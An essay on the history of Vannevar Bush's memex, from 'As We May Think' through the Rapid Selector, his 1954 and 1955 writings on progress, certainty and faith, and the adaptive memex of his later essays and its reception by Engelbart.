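# Vannevar Bush's "For Man to Know" (1955) and the memex

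## Bush and the memex of 1945

The memex is a machine that the American engineer Vannevar Bush (1890–1974) imagined in the 1930s and described in print in July 1945. It would have been a desk that held its owner's books, records and letters on microfilm, with a mechanism for going straight from one item to another along links the owner had made. Nobody built one, but histories of computing regularly mention it, usually as the forerunner of hypertext, the linked text of the web. In 1955 Bush published "For Man to Know" in the Atlantic Monthly, the magazine that had carried the first memex essay, and in 1967 he wrote his last full essay on the memex.

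Bush made his career at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), where he taught electrical engineering, built calculating machines and rose to dean and then vice president. From 1939 to 1955 he was president of the Carnegie Institution of Washington, a private research organisation. During the Second World War he also directed the government's Office of Scientific Research and Development, which coordinated the war work of about six thousand scientists. By the end of the war, according to *It Wasn't All Magic* (Burke, 2002), he was "the most powerful man in American science".

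### The argument of "As We May Think"

*As We May Think* (Bush, 1945) made the memex famous. *The Technical Evolution of Vannevar Bush's Memex* (Barnet, 2008) traces the essay to "Mechanization and the Record", a 1939 typescript, and before that to a 1937 letter in which Bush described a memex-like device to Warren Weaver of the Rockefeller Foundation.

Bush begins by complaining that research piles up faster than anyone can read it. Even a specialist who tries to keep up in a narrow field could not recall much of last month's reading if tested. Mendel's laws of heredity lay unused for a generation because his paper did not reach the few people able to build on it, and Bush thinks similar losses happen all the time. He argues that publication has outgrown the means of using it, which date from "the days of square-rigged ships", rather than that scientists publish too much.

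Next he argues that engineers now have the parts for something better. Leibniz and Babbage had sound ideas for calculating machines, but in their day the parts cost too much and broke too often. By 1945 a factory could make a radio tube for thirty cents. Microfilm could already shrink a page by a factor of 20 in each direction. Bush assumes a factor of 100 in the future, which would cut the bulk of a book by 10,000. The Encyclopaedia Britannica would then fit in a matchbox, and a million volumes would fit in one end of a desk.

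Cheap storage only makes the problem worse, though, since people can hardly consult the record at its present size. The important step is selection, which for Bush means getting the wanted item out of the store. A punched-card machine selects by examining every card, for example to find all of a factory's employees who live in Trenton and know Spanish. An automatic telephone exchange uses the first digit to narrow a million lines to a class, the second to narrow that to a subclass, and so on down to one line. Bush expects both methods to get much faster, but he thinks speed won't fix the main fault, which is in indexing itself. Clerks file each item in one place, by letter or number. The searcher has to know the rules that lead there, and after finding one item has to leave the system and re-enter it to find the next. The mind, Bush writes, "operates by association," snapping from one thought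 to another along a web of trails in the brain. A machine could not match the mind's speed and flexibility, but its recorded trails would not fade as the mind's do.

Barnet notes that the passage on indexing and association is the only block of text that appears word for word in the versions of 1939, 1945 and 1967. It is the core of Bush's case, and its weakest part is the account of indexing. Michael Buckland, a Berkeley scholar of librarianship, objects that Bush ignores how catalogues and classification schemes bring related material together. In *Emanuel Goldberg, electronic document retrieval, and Vannevar Bush's Memex* (1992), he calls Bush's understanding of the subject "severely incomplete". Bush does concede in passing that duplicates get round the rule that an item can be in only one place, and a card catalogue does this by holding several cards for one book. His complaint that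 a user has to leave the system and re-enter it holds up better, and it is the one the memex addresses.

### How the memex would work

The memex looks like an ordinary desk, except for slanting translucent screens on top, a keyboard, and some buttons and levers. Microfilm takes up a small part of the interior, at one end, and machinery fills the rest. The owner buys most of the contents, such as books, periodicals, and newspapers, already on microfilm. To add letters and longhand notes, the owner places them face down on a glass plate and presses a lever to photograph them onto the next blank stretch of film.

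To open a book the owner types its code, and the title page appears on a screen. Pushing a lever to the right turns the pages, and pushing it further skips ten or a hundred at a time. So far this is a very good microfilm reader with an index, and Bush, in *As We May Think*, calls it "conventional". The essential feature is the tying of two items together, which he describes closely enough for an engineer to follow:

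1. The user thinks of a name for the new trail, enters it in a code book and types it on the keyboard.
2. The two items to be joined are side by side on the screens. Each has a row of blank code spaces along the bottom, with a pointer at one of them.
3. The user taps a single key. The trail's name appears in both code spaces, and next to it, out of view, the machine prints a pattern of dots that a photocell can read. The dots on each item give the index number of the other.
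4. From then on, whenever one of the items is on a screen, a button under the code space brings up its partner.

A chain of such pairs is a trail. The owner can page through it with a lever, and an item can belong to many trails.

Bush's example is a man who wonders why the short Turkish bow apparently beat the English longbow in the skirmishes of the Crusades. He finds a sketchy encyclopedia article, then a better passage in a history, and ties the two together. He adds more items and occasionally a comment of his own. When he finds that much depended on the elasticity of the materials, he starts a side trail through textbooks and tables of physical constants and adds a page of his own calculations. Several years later, he and a friend are discussing how people resist innovations. He has a trail on one example, the Europeans' failure to adopt the Turkish bow even though it outranged their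 own. He types a few keys, runs through the trail, photographs all of it and gives the copy to the friend, who puts it in his own memex. Bush also imagines encyclopedias sold with trails already in them, and a profession of "trail blazers" who make trails for others. In the 1945 version, trails stay as their makers leave them. Bush let the machine alter them only in later writings.

Buckland thinks the whole design defeats itself. He argues that a trail is only an index term, a code that marks documents as relevant to some theme. People disagree about relevance and change their minds as they learn, so a trail would suit its maker only until he learned something and would rarely suit anyone else. But the dots link particular items in an order somebody chose, which an index term does not do. The bow trail in Bush's story also stays useful to its maker, who created the links for a question about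 weapons and uses them years later in a conversation about human stubbornness. The worry about other users is harder to dismiss, since the friend gets the trail with its maker there to explain it, and a stranger would not. The design also still depends on an index, because the man has to look up his trail by name in the code book before he can follow its associations.

### What Bush left to people

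Bush wanted machines to do more than store and retrieve information. He thought they could take over wherever thought "runs along an accepted groove", including in arithmetic, the routine transformation of equations, and formal logic. A set of relay circuits, given premises, would produce conclusions with no more errors than an adding machine makes. People would still choose which data to use and which process to apply to them. In Bush's account, a mathematician is someone with intuitive judgement about that choice, and may well be bad at arithmetic. He compared trying to understand the physical world by arithmetic alone to trying to grasp poker through probability theory. "For mature thought there is no mechanical substitute," he wrote. The memex divides the work in the same way, with the owner deciding that two items belong together and the desk storing the connection.

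Many readers saw a blunter version, a condensed, illustrated reprint that the magazine Life ran in September 1945 with a subtitle about a future in which "Man-Made Machines Will Start to Think". Its text, which Micro-Histories' *Memory expanded* reproduces, keeps the sentence on mature thought but omits the poker comparison and the passage that defines the creative part of thinking as the choice of data and process.

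### What the built machines had taught him

Bush's confidence about mechanizing routine thought came from the Differential Analyzer, a working machine he announced in 1931 that solved differential equations with shafts, gears and spinning disks. Its main part was the integrator, a small wheel resting on a flat rotating disk. The further the wheel sits from the disk's centre, the faster the disk drives it. If the disk turns through a small angle dx while a wheel of radius a sits at distance y from the centre, the wheel turns through y dx / a. Its total rotation is therefore (1/a)∫y dx, the area under the curve up to a constant factor. Operators could watch the machine carry out the integration. Bush liked to tell of a mechanic who learned differential equations by helping to build the machine, without any formal teaching. Bush said he had the subject "under his skin". Barnet sees in the analyzer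 the method Bush later used for the memex, which was to combine existing parts into a machine that does a job people had done in their heads.

By the mid-1930s Bush thought mechanical calculation was near its limits. According to Burke, he chose photocells, digital electronics and film as the technologies to exploit next, because magnetic recording was still too delicate. His first attempt was the Comparator, a codebreaking machine for the US Navy. Microfilm tore and reacted to heat and light, so his team switched to punched paper tape, which also caused problems. When the Navy unpacked the finished machine in Washington, it did not start.

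The Rapid Selector came next. Eastman Kodak and the National Cash Register Company each contributed $10,000, and a team at MIT worked on the machine from 1938. The team included Claude Shannon, who later founded information theory. The machine was meant to run reels of 35 mm film past a photoelectric sensor at six feet a second and test 60,000 items a minute. Each item had a pattern of code dots next to its image. When the dots matched the code on the searcher's card, a lamp flashed for a millionth of a second to copy the item. The film moved less than two thousandths of a millimetre during the flash, so it did not have to stop.

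The film was the weak point here too. At such speeds, heat and tension warped it, so the dots no longer lined up with the sensor and the machine could not detect a match. Barnet, who draws on Burke's research, reports that a working machine was ready only in the autumn of 1943, went to Washington for an emergency over Japanese codes, and proved so unreliable that it went straight into storage. The team had also focused so much on speed that it paid little attention to how anyone would code the documents. Buckland, however, calls the prototype a significant engineering achievement, and it may have been both fast and unreliable. *Automatic Librarian* (Physics Today, 1949) described a postwar version as holding nearly half a million catalogue cards on one reel. This version was tested at the Department of Agriculture library, but the librarian in charge, Ralph Shaw, later dropped it as unsatisfactory.

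In "As We May Think", Bush predicts that photocells and microfilm will soon survey items at "a thousand a second", which matches the Selector's 60,000 a minute. He doesn't mention the trouble with the film, though he admits near the end that he has ignored technical difficulties in general. Even at full speed, the Selector would have been too slow for the memex. Scanning a million volumes of 300 pages each, at a thousand pages a second, takes about three and a half days. To respond at the touch of a button, the memex would need to go directly to the right frame, as a telephone exchange goes to the right line, and Bush never specified a film mechanism that could do this.

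### Goldberg's earlier selector

The Selector was not the first machine of its kind. Emanuel Goldberg, a Moscow-born chemist who ran the camera firm Zeiss Ikon in Dresden, applied for a German patent on a microfilm selector in 1927, showed a prototype at a congress in Dresden in August 1931, and received the American patent that December. *Zeiss Ikon's "Statistical Machine"* (Buckland, 1995) explains that in his design, light shines through holes in a search card, then through the moving film, and onto a photocell. When the opaque dots on a frame block every beam, the photocell's current drops, which signals that the document matches the search.

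Bush probably did not know the details of Goldberg's machine. Goldberg's detected darkness and needed only one photocell, while Bush's Selector detected light and needed a bank of them. Buckland doubts that an engineer who had seen the simpler arrangement would have chosen the harder one. A research assistant on the project also recalled no mention of Goldberg. But Kodak, one of Bush's sponsors, certainly knew of the machine, and the examiner of Bush's patent cited it as prior art. Buckland guesses that Bush had heard of the general idea second-hand.

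Some parts of the memex were less original than others. In their 1961 survey, *Information Selection Systems Retrieving Replica Copies*, Thomas Bagg and Mary Elizabeth Stevens of the National Bureau of Standards found that Goldberg's patent already combined storage on film, index codes next to the images, mechanical search and automatic copying. They credit Bush with applying such equipment, until then meant for accounts and statistics, to scientific documents. The reading desk also had forerunners, including one that the inventor Georges Sebille had developed for 300,000 pages. Buckland attributes the essay's influence to skilful writing and Bush's prestige. The information scientist David Bawden, discussing Buckland's later book on Goldberg, replies that a field perhaps needs inspirational writers even when they get some of their sources wrong.

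The memex's trails also had a precursor in print. In 1934 the Belgian bibliographer Paul Otlet called for machines that would keep each piece of information together with its relationships to all the others. He wanted every piece to have a classification code, and a "mechanical and collective brain" to hold them all. Goldberg's machine and the Rapid Selector also relied on codes, which somebody had to put on the film beforehand, and the searcher got whatever matched. Bush's memex, by contrast, belongs to one person, who makes the links while reading, for reasons that need not fit anyone's scheme, and can share them with others.

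## What the 1955 essay says, and what Bush was writing around it

Ten years after "As We May Think", Bush returned to the Atlantic Monthly with "For Man to Know". The essay, his 1954 paper "Scientific Motivation", and his 1955 testimony to Congress on automation were not available for this account, so it does not cover their contents or establish whether the essay mentions the memex.

The long bibliography in Jerome Wiesner's memoir of Bush, which the National Academy of Sciences (2024) keeps online, includes "As We May Think" but not "For Man to Know". The omission proves little, because it also leaves out Bush (1954), a magazine article of May 1954 that came from his report to the Carnegie trustees for 1953. The bibliography does list the other two texts: "Scientific Motivation", which is eight pages long in the proceedings of the American Philosophical Society, and the testimony to a subcommittee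 on economic stabilization, which fills twenty-two pages of the printed hearings.

*The Essential Writings of Vannevar Bush* (Bush, 2022), a collection of fifty-six pieces selected by his biographer G. Pascal Zachary, has nothing called "For Man to Know" either. Three of the pieces are dated 1955: "The Future of Digital Information: Storage, Retrieval, Search, and the Construction of Knowledge", "Faith and Science" and "Why Do We Pursue Science at All?" "Faith and Science" is also the heading of a published excerpt from a letter Bush wrote at Carnegie, so the titles may be Zachary's. If so, one of the other two pieces could be the Atlantic essay under a new name. The first title at least suggests that Bush was still thinking about information machines in 1955, and Monoskop's *Vannevar Bush* dates his draft of "Memex II" to August 1957.

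### An address on progress

On 30 December 1954, near the end of his time as president of the Carnegie Institution, Bush received the William Procter Prize at a scientific meeting in Berkeley. His address, *Science and Progress?* (Bush, 1954), is about whether people have any right to expect that knowledge, or anything else, will keep improving. It is twenty-eight typed pages long and never mentions the memex.

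Bush starts with the history of the expectation of progress. He says the ancients mostly believed in slow decline or in cycles. Francis Bacon saw no limit to what science could do for human life, but did not think success was assured. Condorcet, writing during the French Revolution, was sure that improvement would continue until people were perfect, and in the next century Herbert Spencer made it a law of nature, by analogy with evolution. After two world wars and a depression, gloom replaced this optimism. Bush thinks the optimism was unfounded, but he is just as impatient with the gloom.

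Bush points out that "progress" means more than change in a constant direction. The direction also has to be good, and neither experience nor reason can establish what is good. Evolution doesn't provide a standard either, because although living things may tend to become more complex, complexity could turn out to be fatal, and many species have adapted well to one environment only to fail in the next. Anyone who speaks of progress has therefore assumed some standard, and Bush openly calls his own standards dogmas.

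The first dogma is that knowledge and understanding are good "without regard for their utility in relation to other ends". Here Bush disagrees with Bacon, who he says justified science only by its usefulness. The second dogma is that people should use what they know to improve health, comfort and happiness. Bush derives two lesser goods, freedom and peace, from these dogmas. Freedom matters partly because only free people can think or acquire knowledge freely. Bush also values peace, but he would sometimes go to war to defend freedom.

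Bush does not argue for the first dogma, and by his own reasoning he can't. Later in the address he offers something close to evidence for it when he says that people want to know things they have no use for. They don't study receding galaxies, for example, to build better bombs. This shows that people value knowledge for itself, but not that they are right to.

### Heisenberg, Gödel and the limits of science

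Bush, who had run American war research, is more guarded than one might expect about whether science itself has progressed. He writes that people know far more than their ancestors about what nature's forces can do, but that their explanations have changed completely, and no ultimate standard exists for judging whether the new ones are better. Physicists once thought of light as particles, then as waves in an ether. Now they use both a particle theory and a wave theory without reconciling them.

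In a passage Bush quotes, the philosopher of science Herbert Dingle says that the stock of known relations between phenomena does grow. Franklin connected lightning with laboratory sparks, and that connection still holds, although his electric ether and several later theories of electricity have been abandoned. Maxwell's link between light and electromagnetic oscillations also still holds, although his ether has been abandoned too.

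Bush then turns to certainty, and says Werner Heisenberg and Kurt Gödel had shown most plainly that we lack it. Heisenberg's uncertainty principle says that the more sharply a state fixes one of a pair of quantities, such as a particle's position and momentum, the more spread out the other must be. In its modern form, the spreads Δx and Δp satisfy Δx·Δp ≥ ħ/2, where ħ is a very small constant. Bush doesn't explain or use this principle. He argues that however many experiments agree with a hypothesis, the next may contradict it, and that nothing justifies extending the hypothesis to regions where nobody can test it. This argument about induction is much older, and David Hume could have made it in the eighteenth century. Bush partly admits this when he says that there never was a basis for certainty and that Heisenberg and Gödel only stated the fact more fully.

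The argument relies more on Gödel. Bush reads him as showing that nobody can prove a logical system free of contradiction without stepping outside it. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem establishes only that a consistent formal system cannot prove its own consistency if its axioms can be listed mechanically and it contains enough arithmetic. The theorem does not cover every system built on premises, and it does not cast doubt on any particular proof. But this narrower result is enough for Bush, who wants to deny that deduction can supply the certainty that induction lacks.

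Bush draws too strong a conclusion from this. He says induction can give "a strong probability of truth in a restricted area", and that people who rely on it can control events with a high chance of success. Shortly afterwards he says that science can no more assure us we have reached the truth than dogma can. The two statements are consistent only if "truth" in the second means something beyond successful prediction, such as what reality is like underneath, which seems to be what he means.

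Bush's example is astronomy. He argues that Ptolemy's system of spheres and epicycles could, with enough refinement, match every observation, so to think Newton closer to reality is "a feeling only, a faith if you will". But Newton's law of gravitation also explains the tides and the fall of a stone, and astronomers used it to find Neptune. Earlier in the address, Bush says that people judge theories partly by the range of experience they cover, and by that test Newton's is much better.

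Bush also expects that the limits of the human mind will one day slow the growth of ideas. In 1945 he had proposed a machine to help with one such limit, the weakness of memory, but he proposes no such aid here. He says that the limits have not yet held anyone back, and that people may believe in them only because they have understood so little so far.

### Why inquiry should go on

Bush thinks the public worries too exclusively about atomic and hydrogen bombs, since nations that put their whole scientific effort into weapons would find some way to wipe out populations. He lists chemical warfare, new diseases released by an attacker immune to them, and the blighting of crops and herds. He also warns that a dictator might control people's emotions with drugs developed for mental illness, a danger few people worried about in 1954.

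Bush also does not blame physicists alone for the bomb. He argues that every earlier discovery contributed to it, so if the bomb was a crime, Newton was an arch criminal and Einstein an accomplice. In his view, the general course of science made the weapon inevitable, and American scientists had only made it arrive sooner and kept Hitler or Stalin from getting it first.

Bush then argues that research should continue, for three reasons of very different quality. The first is that suppressing dangerous inquiry would not save anyone, which follows if he is right that others would make the discoveries anyway. The second is that "our simple survival is not worth so much" that people should let their minds go to waste to secure it. This value judgement rests on his dogma about knowledge, and somebody who ranks survival first has no reason to accept it. The third, which he repeats several times,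 is that giving up is not in our nature. This may be true, but it is a prediction and can't show that continuing is wise.

Bush also offers too stark a choice between searching for knowledge and abandoning the search, which would "make vegetables of us". There are many ways to hold back a particular weapon or experiment while research in general continues, and Bush knew about them. Zachary's introduction to *The Essential Writings* describes his secret effort to halt the first test of a hydrogen bomb, and in the address itself Bush wants much tighter control of technical military information. He seems to be defending inquiry as a whole, and would have treated a bomb test as a matter of policy, but the address would be clearer if he had said so.

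Since nothing is certain, Bush recommends acting on the best judgement available and revising it later. He says people can "gamble cheerfully", though he doesn't promise a good outcome.

### Secrets and loyalty

Much of the second half of the address is about the Cold War. Bush expects a stalemate, which he calls the best outcome available, but warns that the stalemate will be an illusion unless the United States can protect its retaliatory forces from a surprise attack. He thinks the greater threat for now is the government's system for deciding whom to trust with secrets.

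Bush had testified at the 1954 security hearing of J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had led the laboratory that designed the atomic bomb. The address doesn't name Oppenheimer, but it condemns a system that endangers people for unpopular opinions even when they contributed much to the war effort. Bush thought there had been real spies and infiltration, mostly just after the war, when Americans were more gullible. By 1954, he thought the damage came from suspicion, which Americans were spreading without Soviet help.

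Bush's case for tolerance is partly practical. When people meet to plan a weapon, the junior ones must be able to disagree with powerful men without fear, or the group loses the benefit of their knowledge. A dictatorship lacks the advantage of such open disagreement. Bush denies that scientists want special treatment, since the protections he asks for would also cover lawyers and diplomats.

One passage comes close to the subject of the memex. Bush complains that spies hardly matter when Americans publish nearly everything in technical articles, advertisements, budget presentations and testimony. Skilled analysts can assemble the scattered pieces into an account of what the military is developing. "As We May Think" had argued that readers could not put the scattered record together, but in 1954 Bush says the other side's readers do it rather well, and he does not mention machines. His remedy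 is to draw a clear line between what voters need to judge policy and the technical detail they can do without.

The address ends on ethics, where Bush places his strongest hopes. He admits that behaviour has improved only a little and that a steady trend is hard to see over the last century and a half, but he finds more encouragement in the whole of recorded history. Nobody now would hang a thief for stealing a sheep, and epics no longer celebrate heroes for their skill in cheating. He judges behaviour by one more dogma, that people should treat each other justly and kindly.

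### The scientist's faith

Bush took up the question of certainty again in 1955, in a letter to employees and supporters of the Carnegie Institution. *Faith & Science*, an abridged excerpt that Zachary introduced and a magazine printed in 2022, begins with a warning that humanity is heading for catastrophe even if it avoids war. Bush writes that fundamental science might help in the long run by preparing the way for useful applications, but it can rarely affect the present course of events. On questions of war, he therefore thinks scientists contribute mainly as citizens.

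Bush then asks why scientists do research. Much of it, he says, is habit or fashion. Many programmes go ahead although the researcher has no clear idea what he is looking for or what it would mean if he found it. Scientists are also often driven by curiosity, the wish to imitate a great teacher, competition, and a sporting pleasure in long odds. But when they reflect, Bush says, they find motives beyond all of these, and beyond any thought of benefit to the human race.

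Bush then compares science with religion. He writes that the scientist "lives by faith" and does so "quite as much" as a deeply religious person. All reasoning about nature rests on the principle of causality, which Bush takes to mean that every natural event has a unique cause and that the present fully determines the future. He says nobody has proved this principle or could prove it, and he credits the philosopher William James with making the point some sixty years earlier. He says that logic, too, starts from premises we accept without proof. Reasoning looks sound to us because we believe it is and because we have removed the main inconsistencies.

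Bush concedes that atomic physics makes some scientists "wobble" on causality, but he should have conceded more. In standard quantum theory, nothing in a radioactive atom's present state determines when it will decay, and the theory gives only a probability. Experimenters can work with that. They have to assume that the probabilities will be the same tomorrow, which is a weaker assumption than unique causes, though they still cannot prove it. So part of Bush's claim still holds, the part he had already made about induction at Berkeley.

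The comparison with religious conviction is looser than "quite as much" suggests. Many physicists gave up strict determinism when experiments made it hard to keep. A working assumption that people will drop when evidence counts against it differs from a creed, even if neither has been proved.

Zachary sees the letter as a forerunner of *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, the 1962 book in which the historian Thomas Kuhn compared scientists' loyalty to a prevailing theory with religious belief. The resemblance is partial, because Kuhn wrote about frameworks that later generations of scientists replace, whereas Bush treated causality and logic as articles of faith that underlie all science at all times. Bush's remarks at Berkeley on Ptolemy and Newton are closer to Kuhn than anything in the excerpt.

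### Did Bush reuse his own words?

The letter and the address share ideas and some phrases. At Berkeley, Bush said that physicists dealing with "the nucleus of the atom" use "a bizarre formula" and hardly care whether it has a model. In the letter, scientists are "confronted with the bizarre" as they delve into "the nucleus of the atom". In both texts, Bush uses the word faith for what science cannot demonstrate and imagines a weapon throwing civilization back to an earlier stage. Yet the excerpt from the letter does not repeat a full sentence from the address. Bush seems to have been rephrasing thoughts he had used before.

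Bush also uses the phrase "scientific motivation" in the letter, where he discusses competition among researchers. The phrase is the title of his 1954 paper, but this overlap alone doesn't show that he copied from one into the other.

Shared themes are weak evidence that Bush reused the letter in "For Man to Know", because he returned to faith, uncertainty and the motives of scientists so often in these years. He was willing to see his Carnegie prose in magazines, as the May 1954 article shows, but only matching sentences would establish that he borrowed from the letter here.

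## How the memex changed in Bush's later writings

About two years after "For Man to Know", Bush returned to the memex in "Memex II", an essay included in James Nyce and Paul Kahn's 1991 collection of his memex texts. Monoskop describes it as a manuscript draft of August 1957. *From Memex to Hypertext*, Landow's 1992 review of the collection, dates it to 1959, and Barnet says it was first published that year. Bush may have kept revising the draft until 1959, but the claim of publication looks like a mistake, because neither Barnet nor Landow names a magazine or book that printed the essay that year, and Monoskop lists no printing before 1991. Most likely Bush left it in his papers, and the engineers who took up his ideas in the 1960s probably never read it.

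### Crystals instead of microfilm

In "Memex II" Bush proposed replacing microfilm with organic crystals, which would store the owner's records through changes in the alignment of their molecules. The code that links one item to another now has several parts. The first identifies a crystal, the next a level inside it, and the rest the item itself.

This coding scheme would let the machine go straight to an item. The Rapid Selector had to scan for it, which made it too slow for a memex. If each part of a code offered a thousand choices, three parts would single out one item in a billion. The scheme resembles the filing by class and subclass that Bush had complained about in 1945, but the machine does the tracing and the owner only presses a button.

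By 1957, IBM already had a disk memory in its 305 RAMAC computer, and a disk memory can also go straight to an address. Barnet points out that the computer industry was not moving towards crystals. But Bush had some reason to look beyond disks, because the RAMAC's held only about five million characters, perhaps ten books of plain text, and he wanted to fit a library in a desk.

### How an adaptive trail works

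The bigger change is that the memex learns. In 1945 Bush saw it as an advantage that the memex's trails did not fade. By the late 1950s he wanted the trails to change with use.

Bush's model was a mechanical mouse that Claude Shannon had built to find its way through a maze. In Bush's description, the mouse bumps into a wall, turns, tries again and eventually finds its way through. When somebody puts it back at the entrance, it makes every turn correctly, because relays under the floor record the direction in which it last left each square.

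Bush described the adaptive trail piecemeal, in several texts. Put together, it works like this:

1. The owner makes and follows trails as in 1945, while the memex keeps a log of what the owner does.
2. Trails in frequent use become more prominent, and neglected ones fade.
3. After a period of observation, the owner instructs the memex to search for material and build a new trail.
4. The memex does so by extending the owner's habits of association, and it can work "even when the owner was not there".

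"Memex Revisited" includes both the log, as *As We Will Think* (Nelson, 1972) notes, and the unattended trail-building. The fading comes from Bush's 1970 memoir, "Pieces of the Action". Barnet writes that the adaptive theme emerged in "Memex Revisited", but Bush had the idea about ten years earlier, since the passage on Shannon's mouse is from "Memex II".

The comparison with the mouse is incomplete because getting through the maze shows which turns were right, while a memex would record only how often its owner used a trail. People often need things they have not looked at for years. The trail on the Turkish bow in "As We May Think" lay unused for several years before its maker wanted it, and under the later rule it might have faded by then.

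In the memoir, Bush still says that a machine should store things more permanently than the mind does. Presumably he meant that the items would survive and only the links between them would weaken. But a stored item that nothing leads to is lost in the way Mendel's paper was, and Bush had invented the memex to prevent that kind of loss.

### A memex that changes its owner

Bush also expected the user to learn from the memex. In "Memex II" he writes that living and working with the machine "remolds the trails of the user's brain". An owner who follows a trail repeatedly comes to remember it vaguely, while the memex keeps the exact version. Nyce and Kahn call this an "active symbiosis" of machine and human memory.

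The modest part of the claim is easy to accept, because people do remember what they go over often. Combined with adaptive trails, however, it could keep the owner returning to the same trails. The memex makes a trail more prominent when the owner follows it, which makes the owner more likely to follow it again. Bush does say that the process includes "creation and discard", which would help if the owner chose well what to discard.

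He then asks whether a son could inherit his father's memex, "refined and polished over the years", and go on from there. "As We May Think" had described a smaller version of this inheritance, in which a master leaves his disciples the scaffolding of his work as well as the results. In "Memex II" Bush hopes that such an inheritance would let something of a great thinker's mind survive death, and that the human race might develop leaders able to save the world from its follies. He ranks this above the conquest of disease.

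A memex could pass on what a father had read and how he connected it, but his son would receive a machine that had spent decades adjusting to his father's habits, including the bad ones. Buckland's concern that a trail rarely suits anyone but its maker therefore applies more strongly to this memex than to the 1945 version, whose trails were fixed.

### The essays of the 1960s

Bush returned to the subject of survival after death in "Science Pauses", which Barnet dates to 1965 and Landow, perhaps working from a reprint, dates to 1967. A section headed "Immortality in a machine" describes the memex again, this time emphasizing how long it would outlast an individual mind. "Immortality" is too strong a word, since only a record and a set of links would last.

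"Memex Revisited" takes up pages 75 to 101 of "Science Is Not Enough", which William Morrow published in October 1967. Bush kept the learning machine but dropped the idea that it would realign its owner's brain cells. He also left out other inventions from the 1945 essay, including a camera worn on the forehead. Nelson reports that the emphasis shifted to videotape.

Barnet finds that engineering detail was steadily disappearing from Bush's published work, and quotes Colin Burke's suggestion that the Selector's failures had made it hard for Bush to think about the memex in concrete terms. The detail did decline, but the crystals and the videotape suggest that Bush had not stopped thinking about hardware altogether.

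The two paragraphs on indexing and association are unchanged from 1939 and 1945, but by 1967 the complaint about indexing needed revision. The US National Library of Medicine had been running computer searches since 1964 that could combine several subject headings, so a searcher no longer had to follow a single path down to an item.

Bush also supposed, with regret, that the personal memex would have to wait until large public institutions had automated their collections. Nelson disagreed, and thought a small community, such as specialists in early Egypt or "everybody at Woods Hole", could start with its own notes, manuscripts and letters, and that the big collections would follow as people asked for them. The web later spread in roughly this way, starting among physicists.

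Kirkus Reviews called the memex "a delightful auxiliary to the brain" in its review of Bush's *Science Is Not Enough* (1967). The reviewer mentioned it alongside an amusing piece on the science of baseball and considered the rest of the book weightier.

### What Bush thought machines could not do

As Bush gave the memex more to do, he became more concerned with defining its limits. In "Memex II" he names two mental processes that machines do well: storing and recalling memories, which he gives to the memex, and logical reasoning, which he gives to computing and analytical machines. He thought both were repetitive when people did them, and that machines would do them better because their trails need not fade and they do not make mistakes in logic.

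Bush writes that the machine can accompany its owner until the owner "becomes an artist" and makes something beautiful out of these mundane processes. He says this region "will always be barred to the machine."

His reasons are partly those he gave in 1945, when he said that a machine can follow an established line of thought but a person has to choose the data and the process. Nyce and Kahn, in Landow's summary, suggest another motive, that Bush moved towards the idea of a thinking machine and then pulled back as a way of "defending against materialism". Kirkus Reviews lists materialist reductionism among the things Bush's 1967 book warns against, which supports their reading.

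Bush's own view of the mind makes it hard to separate creative work from what machines can do. In November 1944 he told Edward Weeks, the editor of the Atlantic Monthly, that much of what brain cells do is "closely parallel to the operation of relay circuits". In 1970 he was still writing of trails "of brain or of machine", and said his own brain worked too fast for him to notice the process. If association is a kind of switching, anyone who thinks machines can never do creative work has to explain what else such work involves. Saying that it has beauty and versatility describes the result but does not show that a machine could never produce it.

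The adaptive memex also took over some of what Bush had called choice in 1945, and what he still reserved for people was narrower and harder to define. By 1967 the desk he described could work overnight without its owner, linking items on the pattern of the owner's earlier decisions. A new trail that joins items nobody has joined before is more than a repetition of those decisions, though Bush could answer that the machine was only continuing its owner's habits.

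### An analogue engineer in a digital age

Critics of the later essays usually say that Bush did not follow computing's shift to digital machines. By the spring of 1950 the Differential Analyzer sat unused in a storeroom, and a year later the US Census Bureau had a UNIVAC, a digital computer that kept its program in memory. Barnet argues that Bush took the idea of machine learning from Shannon but did not use his information theory, and that digital computing influenced no version of the memex. In "Science Pauses" Bush objected that "the brain does not operate by reducing everything to indices and computation". That may be true, but it doesn't follow that a machine must work like a brain to help people think.

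Bush admitted in "Pieces of the Action" that he had fallen behind. A new generation had taken hold, and he "could not possibly catch up with new techniques". He had kept away because he "did not intend to look foolish". In the introduction to Bush's *Essential Writings*, Zachary agrees that Bush had a weak grasp of what digital electronics could do for speed and storage. Zachary's complaint that Bush never experimented with integrated circuits after the war is less fair. Zachary dates them to 1947, the year the transistor was invented, but they came more than a decade later.

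Bush had earlier been involved in digital computing himself. According to the IEEE Computer Society's biography *Vannevar E. Bush*, he apparently began to design an electronic digital calculator for a project called the Rapid Arithmetical Machine soon after giving a paper in 1936. In his memoir, he says he had "little to do with that whole development". The biography describes it as unlikely that he had forgotten the project and suggests that he played it down. Randell (1982), in *From Analytical Engine to Electronic Digital Computer*, credits him with a significant role in the history of program-controlled computers.

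Loyalty to analogue machines also remained reasonable for longer than it seems in hindsight. Owens (1986) notes in *Vannevar Bush and the Differential Analyzer* that the Harvard-IBM Mark I of 1944 and a Bell relay machine were significantly slower than the differential analyzer at computing trajectories. Warren Weaver regretted the analyzer's passing because its workings had "a vividness and directness of meaning" that helped in teaching.

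None of this helps the memex much, because a memex has to store and find documents, not solve equations. Its code dots and crystal addresses were already digital in the ordinary sense, since they used separate marks to tell items apart. Bush lost most by storing pages as pictures. Nelson explains that a system that stores text as characters lets its user change a document letter by letter. Such a system can also link to a phrase, whereas the memex of 1945 linked whole frames of film.

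The better defence of Bush is that he kept describing a machine that one person would sit at, fill with private notes and use for thinking. In the 1950s, computers belonged to institutions, and trained staff ran them. Zachary credits Bush with this idea of a personal machine. It did not depend on particular hardware, so other people could rebuild it with digital parts.

### Which memex did people read?

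The engineer Douglas Engelbart, then a twenty-year-old radar technician, read the Life reprint in a Red Cross library in the Philippines in 1945 and soon forgot about it. Barnet and Tofts, in *Too Dimensional*, report that he didn't return to the article until around 1961, about ten years after he had first imagined himself working at a computer screen. In May 1962 he wrote to Bush that he was "startled to realize" how closely he had followed the same direction. Bush never replied. By 1968 Engelbart's team had a working hypertext system in which a link could point to a single character.

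In 1999 Engelbart told Barnet that Bush's idea of a "co-evolution" of people and machines had inspired him. But the passages on a machine and its owner reshaping each other are in "Memex II", a manuscript Engelbart is unlikely to have seen before he set out his own programme in 1962. He may have found a hint of the idea in Bush's 1945 essay, or read it into Bush's work later.

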